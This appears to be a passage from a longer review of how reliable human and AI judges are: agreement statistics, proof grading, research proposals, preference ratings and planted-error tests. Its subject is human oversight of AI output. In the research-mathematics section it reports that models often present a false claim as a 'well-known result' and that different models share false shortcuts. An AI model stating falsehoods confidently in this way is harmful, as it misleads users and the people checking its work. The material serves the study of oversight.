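The judges in the last three rows are equally good. When nearly all the outputs are correct, a low kappa can mean that the judges can't spot errors, or only that they saw too few errors to show that they can.

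This happens with real experts too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate individual criticisms from human-written and AI-written peer reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two experts rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on 84.7% of the human-written ones and 87.6% of the AI-written ones, but the kappas were 0.12 and 0.47. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 83% for the human-written criticisms and 77% for the AI-written ones. The experts gave the great majority of human-written criticisms the same verdict, which left little room for agreement to exceed chance. Both the low kappa and the high agreement are therefore weak evidence of how well they judged those criticisms.

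Kappa is still useful for comparing sets of material with different mixes of good and bad work. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared AI judges with human graders on two sets of olympiad proofs. The humans failed most of the proofs, so a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with them on 65.9% of one set and 78.4% of the other, with a kappa of 0 on both. One of the AI judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed with the humans on 87% of the first set and 88% of the second, but its kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.61. It passed 81% of the proofs that the humans passed in the first set, but only 61% in the second.

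For three or more judges, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which averages agreement over all pairs of judges. In *PriorProof* (2026), a paper on measuring how novel a proof's technique is, three raters compared 76 pairs of proofs. They were unanimous on 49 (64.5%). On each of the other 27, only two raters agreed, so one of the three possible pairs of raters matched. Average agreement was therefore about 76%, and with chance agreement at about half, Fleiss' kappa came to 0.52. The paper warns against calculating kappa as if every proof in the study were its own category, when the raters were choosing between two options. That mistake would make chance agreement look tiny and raise kappa towards 0.76, although the raters' choices had not changed.

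Krippendorff's alpha also handles several judges, even if some skipped items, and on a scale it can treat a five-point gap as more serious than a one-point gap. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Efficiency of Learning from Proof Blocks Versus Writing Proofs* (2022) reports an alpha of 0.82 for three people grading students' proofs. They had first met to agree on what each line of the grading rubric meant, and the figure covers 56 rubric points from only eight proofs. One of the three then graded 1,170 of the 1,328 proofs in the main study. The alpha shows that the graders had learned to apply one standard, but they could have agreed just as closely using a bad one.

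### From agreement to an error rate

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known attempt to work out experts' error rate from their agreement. The corpus has 5,062 proofs that six AI models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, mostly at high-school olympiad level. Thirteen judges, who had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked the proofs correct or incorrect. They passed 43% of them. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If the judges also passed 43% of these proofs, kappa was about 0.80, as in the example above.

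Dekoninck and colleagues then estimate how often a single judge is wrong. Let p be that error rate, and assume that the judges' mistakes are unrelated. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives p of about 5%. (The equation is also true for p of about 95%, because judges who are nearly always wrong agree just as often. Only outside knowledge rules that out.) With roughly 500 proofs in the comparison, sampling error alone could put p anywhere from about 3.6% to 6.5%.

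The assumption that mistakes are unrelated matters far more than sampling error. As the opening section showed, two judges' average error rate must be at least half their disagreement rate. The mistakes that both of them make come on top of that:

average error rate = half the disagreement rate + share of items on which both are wrong

For these judges the first term is 4.8%. We can't infer the second term from their agreement. If we assume their mistakes are unrelated, it is p², or about a quarter of a percentage point.

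Suppose instead that 5% of the proofs contain a flaw that neither judge can see, so the judges agree on all of these proofs and are wrong each time. To reach 90.4% agreement overall, they must agree on (0.904 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 89.9%, of the remaining proofs. By the same formula as before, their error rate on those is 5.3%. The overall error rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053, or about 10%, which is twice the earlier rate even though agreement and kappa are the same.

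It also matters which way the judges err. A coordinator who reviewed the disagreements in the corpus found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error in the proof, and fewer because the instructions were unclear. Suppose that all the disagreements came from overlooked errors, so that judges never failed a sound proof. Since they failed 57% of proofs and disagreed on 9.6%, each judge would have to miss about 8% of the flawed proofs. The overall error rate would still be about 5%, but all of the errors would be in proofs that the judges approved. The table shows four possibilities that fit 90.4% agreement and a 43% pass rate.

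| Assumption about the judges' mistakes | Wrong verdicts | Approved proofs that are flawed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated, and as common on sound proofs as on flawed ones | 5% | 7% |
| Unrelated, and all of them missed flaws | 5% | 12% |
| As in the first row, plus 5% of proofs with a flaw neither judge can see | 10% | 19% |
| As in the second row, plus 5% of proofs with a flaw neither judge can see | 10% | 24% |

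Someone who wants to train a model on the approved proofs would care most about the last column. The agreement figure is consistent with any value there from 7% to 24%, or higher if the judges share more blind spots. The 5% is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real share.

There are good reasons to think the judges' errors are positively correlated. Some flaws are harder to see than others, so a flaw that one competent reader misses is more likely than average to be missed by another. The judges also had similar training, worked from the same instructions and, where an official solution existed, read the same one. After the first few hundred proofs, they also saw an AI-written summary of each proof that pointed out possible problems without giving a verdict. To check whether the summaries had swayed the judges, Dekoninck and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those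 of the model that wrote the summaries, o4-mini, before and after the change. Agreement did not change significantly, which is reasonable evidence that the judges did not simply adopt the model's opinions. It doesn't show that two judges who read the same summary stayed independent of each other, because both may have looked less hard for a flaw that the summary left out.

Shared blind spots also affect comparisons between people and AI. The paper uses the 90.4% as the human baseline for AI judges. GPT-5 matched the human verdicts on 89.3% of test proofs, and on 90.8% when the researchers took the majority of five attempts. They conclude that it judges proofs about as well as people do. The comparison is fair in that both figures measure agreement with a human verdict, but neither measures accuracy. If 10% of the human verdicts were wrong, as in the blind-spot example, a flawless judge would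 score 90%, slightly below both the human baseline and GPT-5's majority vote.

The judges' doubts were of limited help in finding errors. They marked their verdicts as uncertain for less than 3% of proofs, but their disagreements imply that at least 4.8% of verdicts were wrong. So even if every verdict marked uncertain was wrong, more than a third of the wrong verdicts were not marked. The judges could also decline to grade proofs they found too convoluted, which may have kept some of the hardest cases out of the comparison.

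When two judges disagree, a third often decides. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 48 experts and more than 1,300 AI-written proofs at university level. Two experts graded the solutions to each problem whenever possible, and a third settled any disagreements. This works well if mistakes are unrelated, since three judges who are each wrong 5% of the time would together get about 0.7% of verdicts wrong. In the blind-spot example, though, a third judge only reduces the error rate from 10% to about 5.8%, because the third judge never looks at the proofs on which the first two agreed, and these include all the ones with an invisible flaw.

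### Research mathematics and the question of why a proof fails

Graders have less to guide them in research mathematics than in competitions, where problems have known solutions and there is a long tradition of marking. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on problems that mathematicians wrote from their own fields. Each mathematician grades the models' answers to their own problems from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution), without knowing which model wrote which answer. To check how reliable this grading is, several people graded the answers to 18 of the problems, which gave 144 comparisons between two graders. The graders gave exactly the same score in 56.2% of comparisons and were within one point of each other in 89.6%. Kappa was 0.40.

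The second percentage is less impressive than it looks, because two people picking scores uniformly at random on a four-point scale would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time. The same percentage would mean more on a scale with more points, where chance agreement is lower.

Graders also answered yes-or-no questions about each answer. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether its end result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether its logic was incorrect, 70.4% on whether it contained a calculation error, and 74.4% on whether it contained made-up facts. These figures exclude comparisons in which a grader answered "not sure" or "not applicable". If two graders each found faulty logic in half of the answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 66.7% agreement would give a kappa of 0.33. If they both found it in more or fewer than half, kappa would be lower. If we again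 assume that mistakes are unrelated, the formula used for the olympiad judges implies that each grader would be wrong about the logic 21% of the time.

That is a problem for oversight, because human readers are needed most for checking the logic. A simple program can often compare a final answer with a key, but a right answer doesn't guarantee a sound argument. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the score of one model, o3, fell by almost 30% when they required a valid proof as well as a correct final answer. Schmitt and colleagues report that faults can be hard to find, because a model often presents a single false claim or simplifying assumption as a "well-known result" and gets everything else right. Different models sometimes take the same false shortcut, so a user who asks a second model for confirmation may get the same mistake.

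The low agreement may overstate how unreliable the normal grading is. Schmitt and colleagues inspected the disagreements and found that the extra grader had sometimes marked a solution wrong without knowing that a theorem cited by the model exists and applies. They expect this to happen much less with the usual graders, who are experts on their own questions. These mistakes are false rejections, whereas most disagreements over olympiad proofs came from a judge approving a flawed proof. The same pair of experts can presumably make both kinds of mistake.

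Their explanation is plausible, but it accounts for only some of the disagreements. Authors also meet unfamiliar arguments, and one grader wrote of being "not familiar with the correct solution from the models". A proper test would need two graders who know each question equally well, and for many research questions hardly anyone besides the author may qualify. The sample is also effectively smaller than 144, because all the comparisons come from 18 questions and a question that is hard to grade for one answer is likely to be hard for the others. Overall agreement was at least 80% on half of the questions and below 60% on one.

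Two judges who both reject a proof may do so for different reasons. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level mathematicians checked AI solutions to university exercises. For 180 of the solutions, a second mathematician did the same without seeing the first one's verdict or any AI judgment. They agreed on 89.4% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.77. Each also had to name the first step containing a real error, and they picked the same step only 52.8% of the time and steps at most one apart 76.9% of the time. When they named different steps, at least one of them had either missed an earlier error or objected to a step that was fine. The labels are therefore much less reliable for teaching a model where its reasoning goes wrong than the 89.4% suggests.

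The researchers also deliberately included many solutions on which repeated AI checks had given conflicting results. This made the test harder, but it also means that the agreement and the kappa might be different on ordinary solutions.

Detailed marking instructions can reduce disagreement. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two people marked 50 high-school exam answers using the same step-by-step rubric, with the second marking blind. They gave identical marks to 41 answers and differed by one point on the other nine. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), five experts scored 435 AI-written olympiad proofs from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme for each problem, and 41% of the proofs received scores from more than one expert.

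| Study | Material | Marked more than once | Agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mao and colleagues | Students' exam answers | 50 answers | 82% exact, 100% within one point | not given |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | AI proofs, mostly olympiad level | about 500 proofs | 90.4% on correct or incorrect | about 0.80 (calculated above) |
| Fang and colleagues | AI solutions, university level | 180 solutions | 89.4% on correct or incorrect | 0.77 |
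| Ma and colleagues | AI proofs, olympiad level, scored 0–7 | about 180 proofs | 87.5% within one point | not given |
| Schmitt and colleagues | AI answers, research level, scored 0–3 | 18 questions, 144 comparisons | 56.2% exact, 89.6% within one point | 0.40 |

The rows use different scales and mixes, so small differences between them mean little. The research-level answers do stand out, but they combine the hardest material with the least detailed grading standard, and the table can't separate the effects of the two.

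Experts who use the same marking scheme can also make the same mistakes. In Ma and colleagues' study, an AI model wrote the schemes, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. Two experts who follow one of the remaining schemes may agree on a score that neither would have given without it. To guard against this, the researchers told the experts to treat the scheme as a reference and to give full credit for valid alternative methods, which probably reduces agreement somewhat but makes the scores more accurate.

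### When neither judge is wrong

Experts can sometimes disagree without either being wrong, although the discussion so far has assumed that each question has one right answer. In *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025), two experienced mathematics teachers judged 150 pieces of children's mathematical drawing and handwriting. They agreed on about 76%, with a kappa of 0.45 (in a version that counts near misses as partial agreement). After a third teacher reviewed the disagreements, the researchers concluded that experts could reasonably differ on 10 to 20 of the 150 items. The two teachers had disagreed on about 36 items, so even if they disagreed on all the ambiguous ones, 16 to 26 disagreements would remain in which at least one teacher was probably wrong.

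The paper suggests that a kappa of 0.45 to 0.50 may be close to the best that anyone, including an AI, could do on this task. But there are too few ambiguous items to support a ceiling that low. If two careful judges disagreed only on those items, they would agree on 87% to 93% of all items.

Grading proofs is also ambiguous, because the grader has to decide how much a proof may leave out. Grayzel took 40 proofs on which a panel of three AI judges and the human grader had disagreed, and had a stronger model regrade them without seeing either verdict. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the panel on 18. Its explanations often depended on a single question of standards, such as whether a solver may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The scale also caused many of the disagreements. In the full comparison, the panel passed 45 proofs that the human failed, and the human had given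 32 of those a 4 or 5 out of 7. The AI judges could only give 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round such a proof down to a clear fail or up to a pass. Human judges who must give a yes-or-no verdict also have to round, and two who see the same gap in a proof may round differently.

Giving the same judge the same item twice can help separate unclear standards from differences between people. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a set of mathematical questions about wireless communication, provides an accidental example. Experts rated candidate questions on a five-point scale. In 168 cases, the records contain more than one rating of a question by the same expert, and in 74 of those cases the ratings conflict. Some of the experts may have been rating a revised version of the question, but a judge who can't reproduce their own score will have trouble matching anyone else's. Different experts gave the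 same score in only 32.5% of 2,456 comparisons, compared with 20% expected from evenly spread random scores. Their scores were within one point of each other in 79.6% of comparisons, compared with 52% for random scores. The paper presents these ratings as a record of how the questions were screened and doesn't claim that they are reliable.

Low agreement between expert judges is strong evidence that some of the verdicts are wrong or that the question is flawed, and reading the disputed items will often show which. High agreement is much weaker evidence that the verdicts and the question are sound, because judges can make the same mistakes. Adding judges with the same training and materials does little to expose shared mistakes. Finding them requires a check that fails in different ways from the judges, such as a computer-verified proof or a test in which someone already knows where the flaw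 is.

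## Judgements that have no answer key

Much of what AI systems write has no verified proof or known flaw to test a human judge against. When a model proposes a research project, drafts a company's strategy or tries to give a helpful answer, the only standard is people's opinions of the result. Researchers can check whether judges agree with each other or with their own earlier verdicts, but not whether they are right.

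Scientists already judge without an answer key when they review each other's papers. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, whose organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. That is better than chance, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of papers would reject about 75% of each other's choices. But the results don't show which committee was right when they differed, or whether there was a right answer.

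### An answer key made of opinions

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to build an answer key from such opinions. They wanted to test whether AI models can tell good AI safety research proposals from weak ones, so they needed pairs of proposals on which experienced people agree. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged the proposals, four to a question. They scored each proposal from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong. The four judges on each question then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

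Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers who had judged the same question but had not discussed it with that person. They excluded ties, so guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% of 109 comparisons | 46% of 91 |
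| Medium | 49% of 149 | 42% of 136 |
| Strong | 59% of 70 | 68% of 58 |
| Any | 53% of 328 | 49% of 285 |

Before discussion, experienced researchers agreed 53% of the time, about as often as coin flips would. Discussion alone didn't help, since overall agreement fell to 49%. Baig and colleagues report a rise from 53% to 68%, but they got it by combining discussion with dropping the four-fifths of verdicts given without strong confidence.

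For those confident verdicts, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with so few comparisons the gap could easily be luck. Partners who have just talked also tend to end up with similar scores, so the later comparisons are less independent than their number suggests. Baig and colleagues do have some evidence that talking matters. When they averaged the partners' original scores instead of letting them talk, agreement was only 57%, though on just 44 comparisons. Discussion could plausibly help because a researcher who still feels strongly after hearing a colleague's objections has probably caught any misreading and thought about the best case for the other proposal.

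### Where the 77% comes from

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166 pairs, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

In 74 of these pairs the two proposals answer different research questions, and often nobody in an opposing pair had scored both. The estimate gets around this by drawing one score at random from the opposing pair for each proposal. Suppose the researcher who set the answer gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2. The opposing researchers gave A a 4 and a 2, and gave B a 3 and a 2. There are four equally likely draws:

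- 4 for A and 3 for B, which agrees with the answer
- 4 for A and 2 for B, which also agrees
- 2 for A and 3 for B, which disagrees
- 2 for A and 2 for B, a tie, which drops out

Without the tie, the chance of agreement is two in three. When both proposals in a pair answer the same question, the opposing researchers have scored both, so the estimate uses their own preferences. Seven of the 92 pairs ended in ties, and agreement on the other 85 was 77%.

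The more usual measure counts only other researchers who scored both proposals. It gives 83%, but Baig and colleagues could apply it to only 50 of the 92 pairs. It may be higher partly because a strict marker is strict with both proposals, so the strictness cancels out. In the example, the 2 for A may have come from a strict marker and the 3 for B from a generous one, and the apparent disagreement would then be about how to use the scale. Baig and colleagues think 77% is slightly too low for this reason. The 50 pairs may also be easier than the rest, and with so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance.

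Both numbers apply only to cases where a confident person saw a big difference, so they don't show how often safety researchers normally agree about proposals. For a preference picked at random from the original data, the expected agreement should be about 53%. The filtering isn't circular, because it doesn't use the opposing pair's opinions. But Baig and colleagues tested the effect of their filters on the same verdicts that produced the 77%, so that figure may be slightly too high. The answers also come from few people, with two of the ten researchers setting 65 of the 92 and four setting none.

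The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' answers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 77% for people, but the people had talked to a colleague and the model had not. Before discussion, researchers who were strongly confident and saw a gap of at least two points agreed with the opposing pair 59% of the time when the proposals answered different questions, and 46% of the time when they answered the same one. The model judged different pairs of proposals, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they give little reason to think that researchers working alone would have done much better than the model.

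### Ten minutes per proposal

The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal in all. Their low agreement may be mostly a result of haste, since ten minutes is arguably too short to judge a four-month research project. The professionals who graded work for OpenAI's *GDPval* spent more than an hour on each comparison.

The discussions partly support the objection. Baig and colleagues recorded them and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

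| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
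| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, gaps in knowledge, confusion over the text and doubts about how far a proposal had to answer the question together make up 37% of the total. More time, clearer writing or better instructions might have prevented these. More time would do less about differences in priorities. In one discussion, a researcher favored a project to check whether jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) leave detectable traces. She saw it as a simple first step that other work could build on, but her partner thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other, agreed to disagree, and barely changed their rankings.

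Disagreements about facts are harder to classify. Whether a technique generalises has a right answer, but the researchers had to judge the proposal before anyone had run the experiment. One of them was presumably wrong without being careless.

### Whether judges agree with themselves

Researchers can also measure a judge's stability, without an answer key or a second judge, by giving the judge the same items twice. Stability is the share of repeated items that get the same verdict both times.

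Suppose a judge comparing any two answers picks the one they usually prefer 80% of the time. If they judge the same pair again after forgetting their first verdict, they will repeat it 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A second judge with the same preferences and the same inconsistency would also agree with the first 68% of the time. An observer who saw them disagree on almost a third of the pairs might conclude that they had different preferences.

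*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often real users repeated their own judgements of AI answers. Participants compared two AI answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on stored facts about them. Nobody else can say which answer a participant would rather get, so these judgements have no answer key. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. They repeated 74% of the choices they had first rated "much better" and 59% of those they had rated "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", which is a milder inconsistency than preferring the other answer.

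A judge's ratings can be inconsistent because the judge has learned to notice more. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a member of the community that the images were meant to represent rated some of them again after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was only moderate (weighted kappa 0.54). When the researchers looked at the changed ratings, they found that the person seemed to have become better at noticing errors in how the images showed the community, and that the images were not ambiguous. The later ratings are therefore probably better, but measuring reliability by agreement between rounds would favour a judge who had learned nothing in those six months.

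The repeat tests so far are small. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and gave the same overall rating when asked again in 16 of 24 cases. Most of the other ratings changed by one point. Similarity is easier to judge than quality, so this may be close to a best case.

### Defending a choice they didn't make

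In choice blindness experiments, first published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people doing the kind of rating that developers use to train AI models.

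Wu recruited 50 people online. Each person chose the better response in 20 pairs of AI responses taken from a public training dataset. For ten of the pairs, the next page showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. In four of those ten cases, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% unchallenged. In 39 of the 50 cases, the participant objected to none of the four swaps. One participant had picked an answer explaining how the name "morning star" might have passed from Venus to Lucifer. The page instead showed the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

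The 91% doesn't mean that people had forgotten their choice in nine cases out of ten. AI models, followed by some manual checks, sorted the justifications by which response they described:

| Justification | Number of swaps |
| --- | --- |
| Objected to the swap | 18 |
| Gave reasons that fit the original choice | 69 |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 |
| Too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it") | 71 |

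In about a third of cases, people wrote about the response they had actually chosen, so they seem to have remembered something of it. Some also noticed the swaps without saying so, since nine participants who had not flagged any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The clearest cases of choice blindness are the 42 swaps (21%) in which people defended the response they had rejected.

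The design also made the swaps hard to spot, because the page showed only one response, without a label, whereas professional rating tools often keep both in view. The participants were crowd workers reading short answers to other people's questions, and they may not have cared much which was better. Wu didn't ask anyone to make the same choice again, so the experiment doesn't measure how stable their choices were, and someone could choose the same response every time and still not notice a swap a moment later.

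The result does undermine the practice of asking raters to explain their choices as a check on quality. The justifications people wrote after an unnoticed swap were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as long to write. A supervisor who read them would have had trouble telling which ones explained a choice the rater had actually made.

Wu also tested how unreliable preferences affect a reward model, which learns to predict which answer raters prefer. When Wu reversed a random 10% of the training labels, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, too little to alarm most developers. But the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers also shrank, and reversing about 16% of the labels halved it. For the larger model, halving the gap took about 33%. Reversing labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more harm than reversing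 them on the clearest 30%. People are also least consistent on close calls, although an inconsistent rater would get only some of them backwards, and Wu reversed them all.

### Mistakes, missing facts and different values

Doctors' verdicts on AI health advice suggest that judges also disagree because they don have enough information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians gave for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI answers to health questions. In each verdict, a physician judged whether an answer met one criterion, for example on when to send someone to emergency care. Most cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They passed answers 77% of the time, and two graders passing answers at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of cases.

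Strict and lenient physicians don't explain much of this. Differences between individual physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders hardly changed the disagreement rate. What made a clearer difference was the kind of question. A separate group process among physicians had labeled some of the questions by type of uncertainty:

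| Type of question | Cases on which physicians split |
| --- | --- |
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

If a user asks about chest pain without giving an age, one physician may picture a healthy 20-year-old and another a 60-year-old smoker. They can reach opposite verdicts even though they share the same values and neither has made a mistake. More surprisingly, real medical uncertainty made no difference to whether physicians agreed. Perhaps they easily agree that an answer should admit when the evidence is unsettled.

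However, these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the data can't show how much of the rest comes from individual physicians' inconsistency, because none of them graded the same case twice. It could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who examined the same borderline breast biopsies twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

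When two judges disagree, a reasonable test is whether they still disagree after getting the same facts and reading the text properly. If one of them withdraws the verdict, it was a mistake. If both keep their verdicts and can explain why, they probably value different things. Discussion is one way to run this test, though a judge may also give in to a more forceful partner. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), experts discuss large gaps in their ratings and may add a new rating if they overlooked something, but the original is always kept so that evidence of the disagreement isn't lost.

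Cooper and colleagues also reduce disagreement by asking a narrower question. In philosophy and similar fields, experts may never agree on whether, say, utilitarianism is true, so they ask for ratings of a particular objection to a particular argument, with separate scores for how central its target is, how much damage it does and whether its claims are correct. In one example, three raters gave a bad objection 0, 0 and 0.05 overall and a good one 0.95, 1 and 1. Most of the ratings come from a single expert, though, so agreement can't be measured for many of the 951 objections.

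Splitting a verdict this way can also show where people disagree. Kim and colleagues had their scientists rate separately whether each criticism of a research paper was correct, significant and supported by sufficient evidence. One would expect more disagreement about significance than about correctness, because scientists can check a factual claim against the paper but can judge how much it matters only by their own priorities.

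Developers usually reduce the verdicts on an item to a single label, often by majority vote. How much information this loses depends on why the judges disagreed. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two sets of human preferences between AI answers. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Voting works well for removing random mistakes. But if 60% of users want short answers and 40% want detailed ones, voting will produce data in which short answers are simply better, and a model trained on that data will serve the 40% badly.

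*NUTMEG* (2025) proposes a statistical method that estimates a separate answer for each relevant group of raters while giving less weight to unreliable individuals. This protects minority views, but a method based only on patterns of agreement could also record a group's shared mistake as its point of view. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) examines each rater's own habits, on the theory that an out-of-character vote is more likely a slip than a real difference of opinion. This could catch a physician who normally insists on a warning and once forgets to, but not one who has always been wrong about when a warning is necessary.

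## How many planted errors human checkers catch

Even without a full answer key, researchers can test judges with planted errors, mixed in with clean work as the opening section described.

### Catch rates, false alarms and the ROC curve

Such a test gives a catch rate (1 minus the false approval rate) and a false alarm rate (the false rejection rate). Both go up when a judge becomes more suspicious.

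If judges give graded answers, researchers can look at the whole trade-off. Suppose a judge sees 100 outputs with a planted error and 100 clean ones, and rates agreement with each from 1 to 5. The experimenter has to decide which ratings count as an objection:

| Ratings that count as an objection | Planted errors caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 1 or 2 | 45% | 10% |
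| 1 to 3 | 65% | 30% |
| 1 to 4 | 90% | 70% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots each row of the table as a point, with false alarms on the horizontal axis and catches on the vertical axis. A line joins the points, from the corner where nothing counts as an objection to the corner where everything does. The area under the curve is the same AUC that researchers use for confidence, so a judge who guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The judge in the table gets 0.73.

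The area doesn't depend on which cutoff the experimenter chooses between agreement and objection. But a real checking process needs a cutoff, so anyone running one also needs to know the catch rate and false alarm rate at that cutoff.

### Wrong ratings of teaching videos

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested experts who were checking an AI's judgments. Their system rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's ratings and reasons, rated their agreement with each rating on a five-point scale, and could revise their own ratings. In the instructions, the researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention having altered some of its ratings.

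The researchers changed 34 of the 120 AI ratings by at least two points. They later threw out 8 of these changes as unfair tests, which left 26 planted errors, of which 9 were too generous and 17 too harsh. For comparison, they used 80 unaltered ratings that were within a point of the reference answer.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the sound ratings. Across the full agreement scale, the area under the ROC curve was 0.77. Yes-or-no answers with the same catch and false alarm rates would have given 0.67, so a supervisor who recorded only the experts' objections would lose useful information.

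The experts caught bigger errors more often. They flagged 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They missed nearly half of the four-point errors even though an error that size changes the worst possible rating to the best, or the reverse.

One weakness is that a single researcher set the reference answers after reading the AI's commentary. But when Dong and colleagues replaced those answers with averages of the experts' unaided ratings, calculated in four different ways, the area stayed at 0.77 or 0.78.

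Experts seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of them when the AI's rating contained a planted error and 17% when it was sound. As Dong and colleagues conclude, experts often recognize a bad output without changing their score. This is the right response when the expert's own rating is better than the AI's. Of the roughly 66 ratings that experts revised after seeing a planted error, only about 11 moved towards the error and away from the reference answer.

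The harm the missed errors would do therefore depends on whose rating is final. If a school used the AI's rating unless an expert objected, each expert would let through 56% of these errors on average. If it used the expert's own rating, most of the errors would have no effect. A test of oversight should measure both how many errors people notice and how many remain in the final result, because neither number can be worked out from the other.

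### Faulty reports of clinical trials

The largest test of human checkers dates from 2008. Researchers took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, and added errors such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, 607 reviewers for a medical journal took part. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on failures of peer review, reports that each paper contained nine major and five minor errors, and that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each one.

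The average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the paper with the lowest result and about 3 (a third) in the paper with the highest. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of catching each error in the first paper, the number caught would have had a standard deviation of about 1.4, but it was 1.9, so some reviewers must have been considerably better or more thorough than others. An editor who receives only one review can't tell which kind of reviewer wrote it.

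In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the same task to 15 AI models and posted the results as a preprint on medRxiv. According to a Polish news report, Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the models found between 53% and 96% of the planted errors, compared with 27% for the human reviewers in 2008. The human figure is slightly below 29%, probably because it includes the minor errors.

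Models might have done well on the old papers because their training data included published discussions of them. The journalist Гоменюк (2026) explains in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that the team therefore planted the same 14 types of error in trial reports published in 2026. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, caught 99% of the errors in the new papers, so earlier exposure is unlikely to explain its result. Two other AI models scored every review against a fixed answer key, with the reviewer's identity hidden. The reviewing models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per review.

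The gap between 27% and 99% is too large for scoring details to explain, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The human reviewers worked 18 years earlier and didn't know about the planted errors. They were doing an ordinary review, in which a reviewer may leave out minor faults they notice, or stop looking after finding one good reason to reject the paper.

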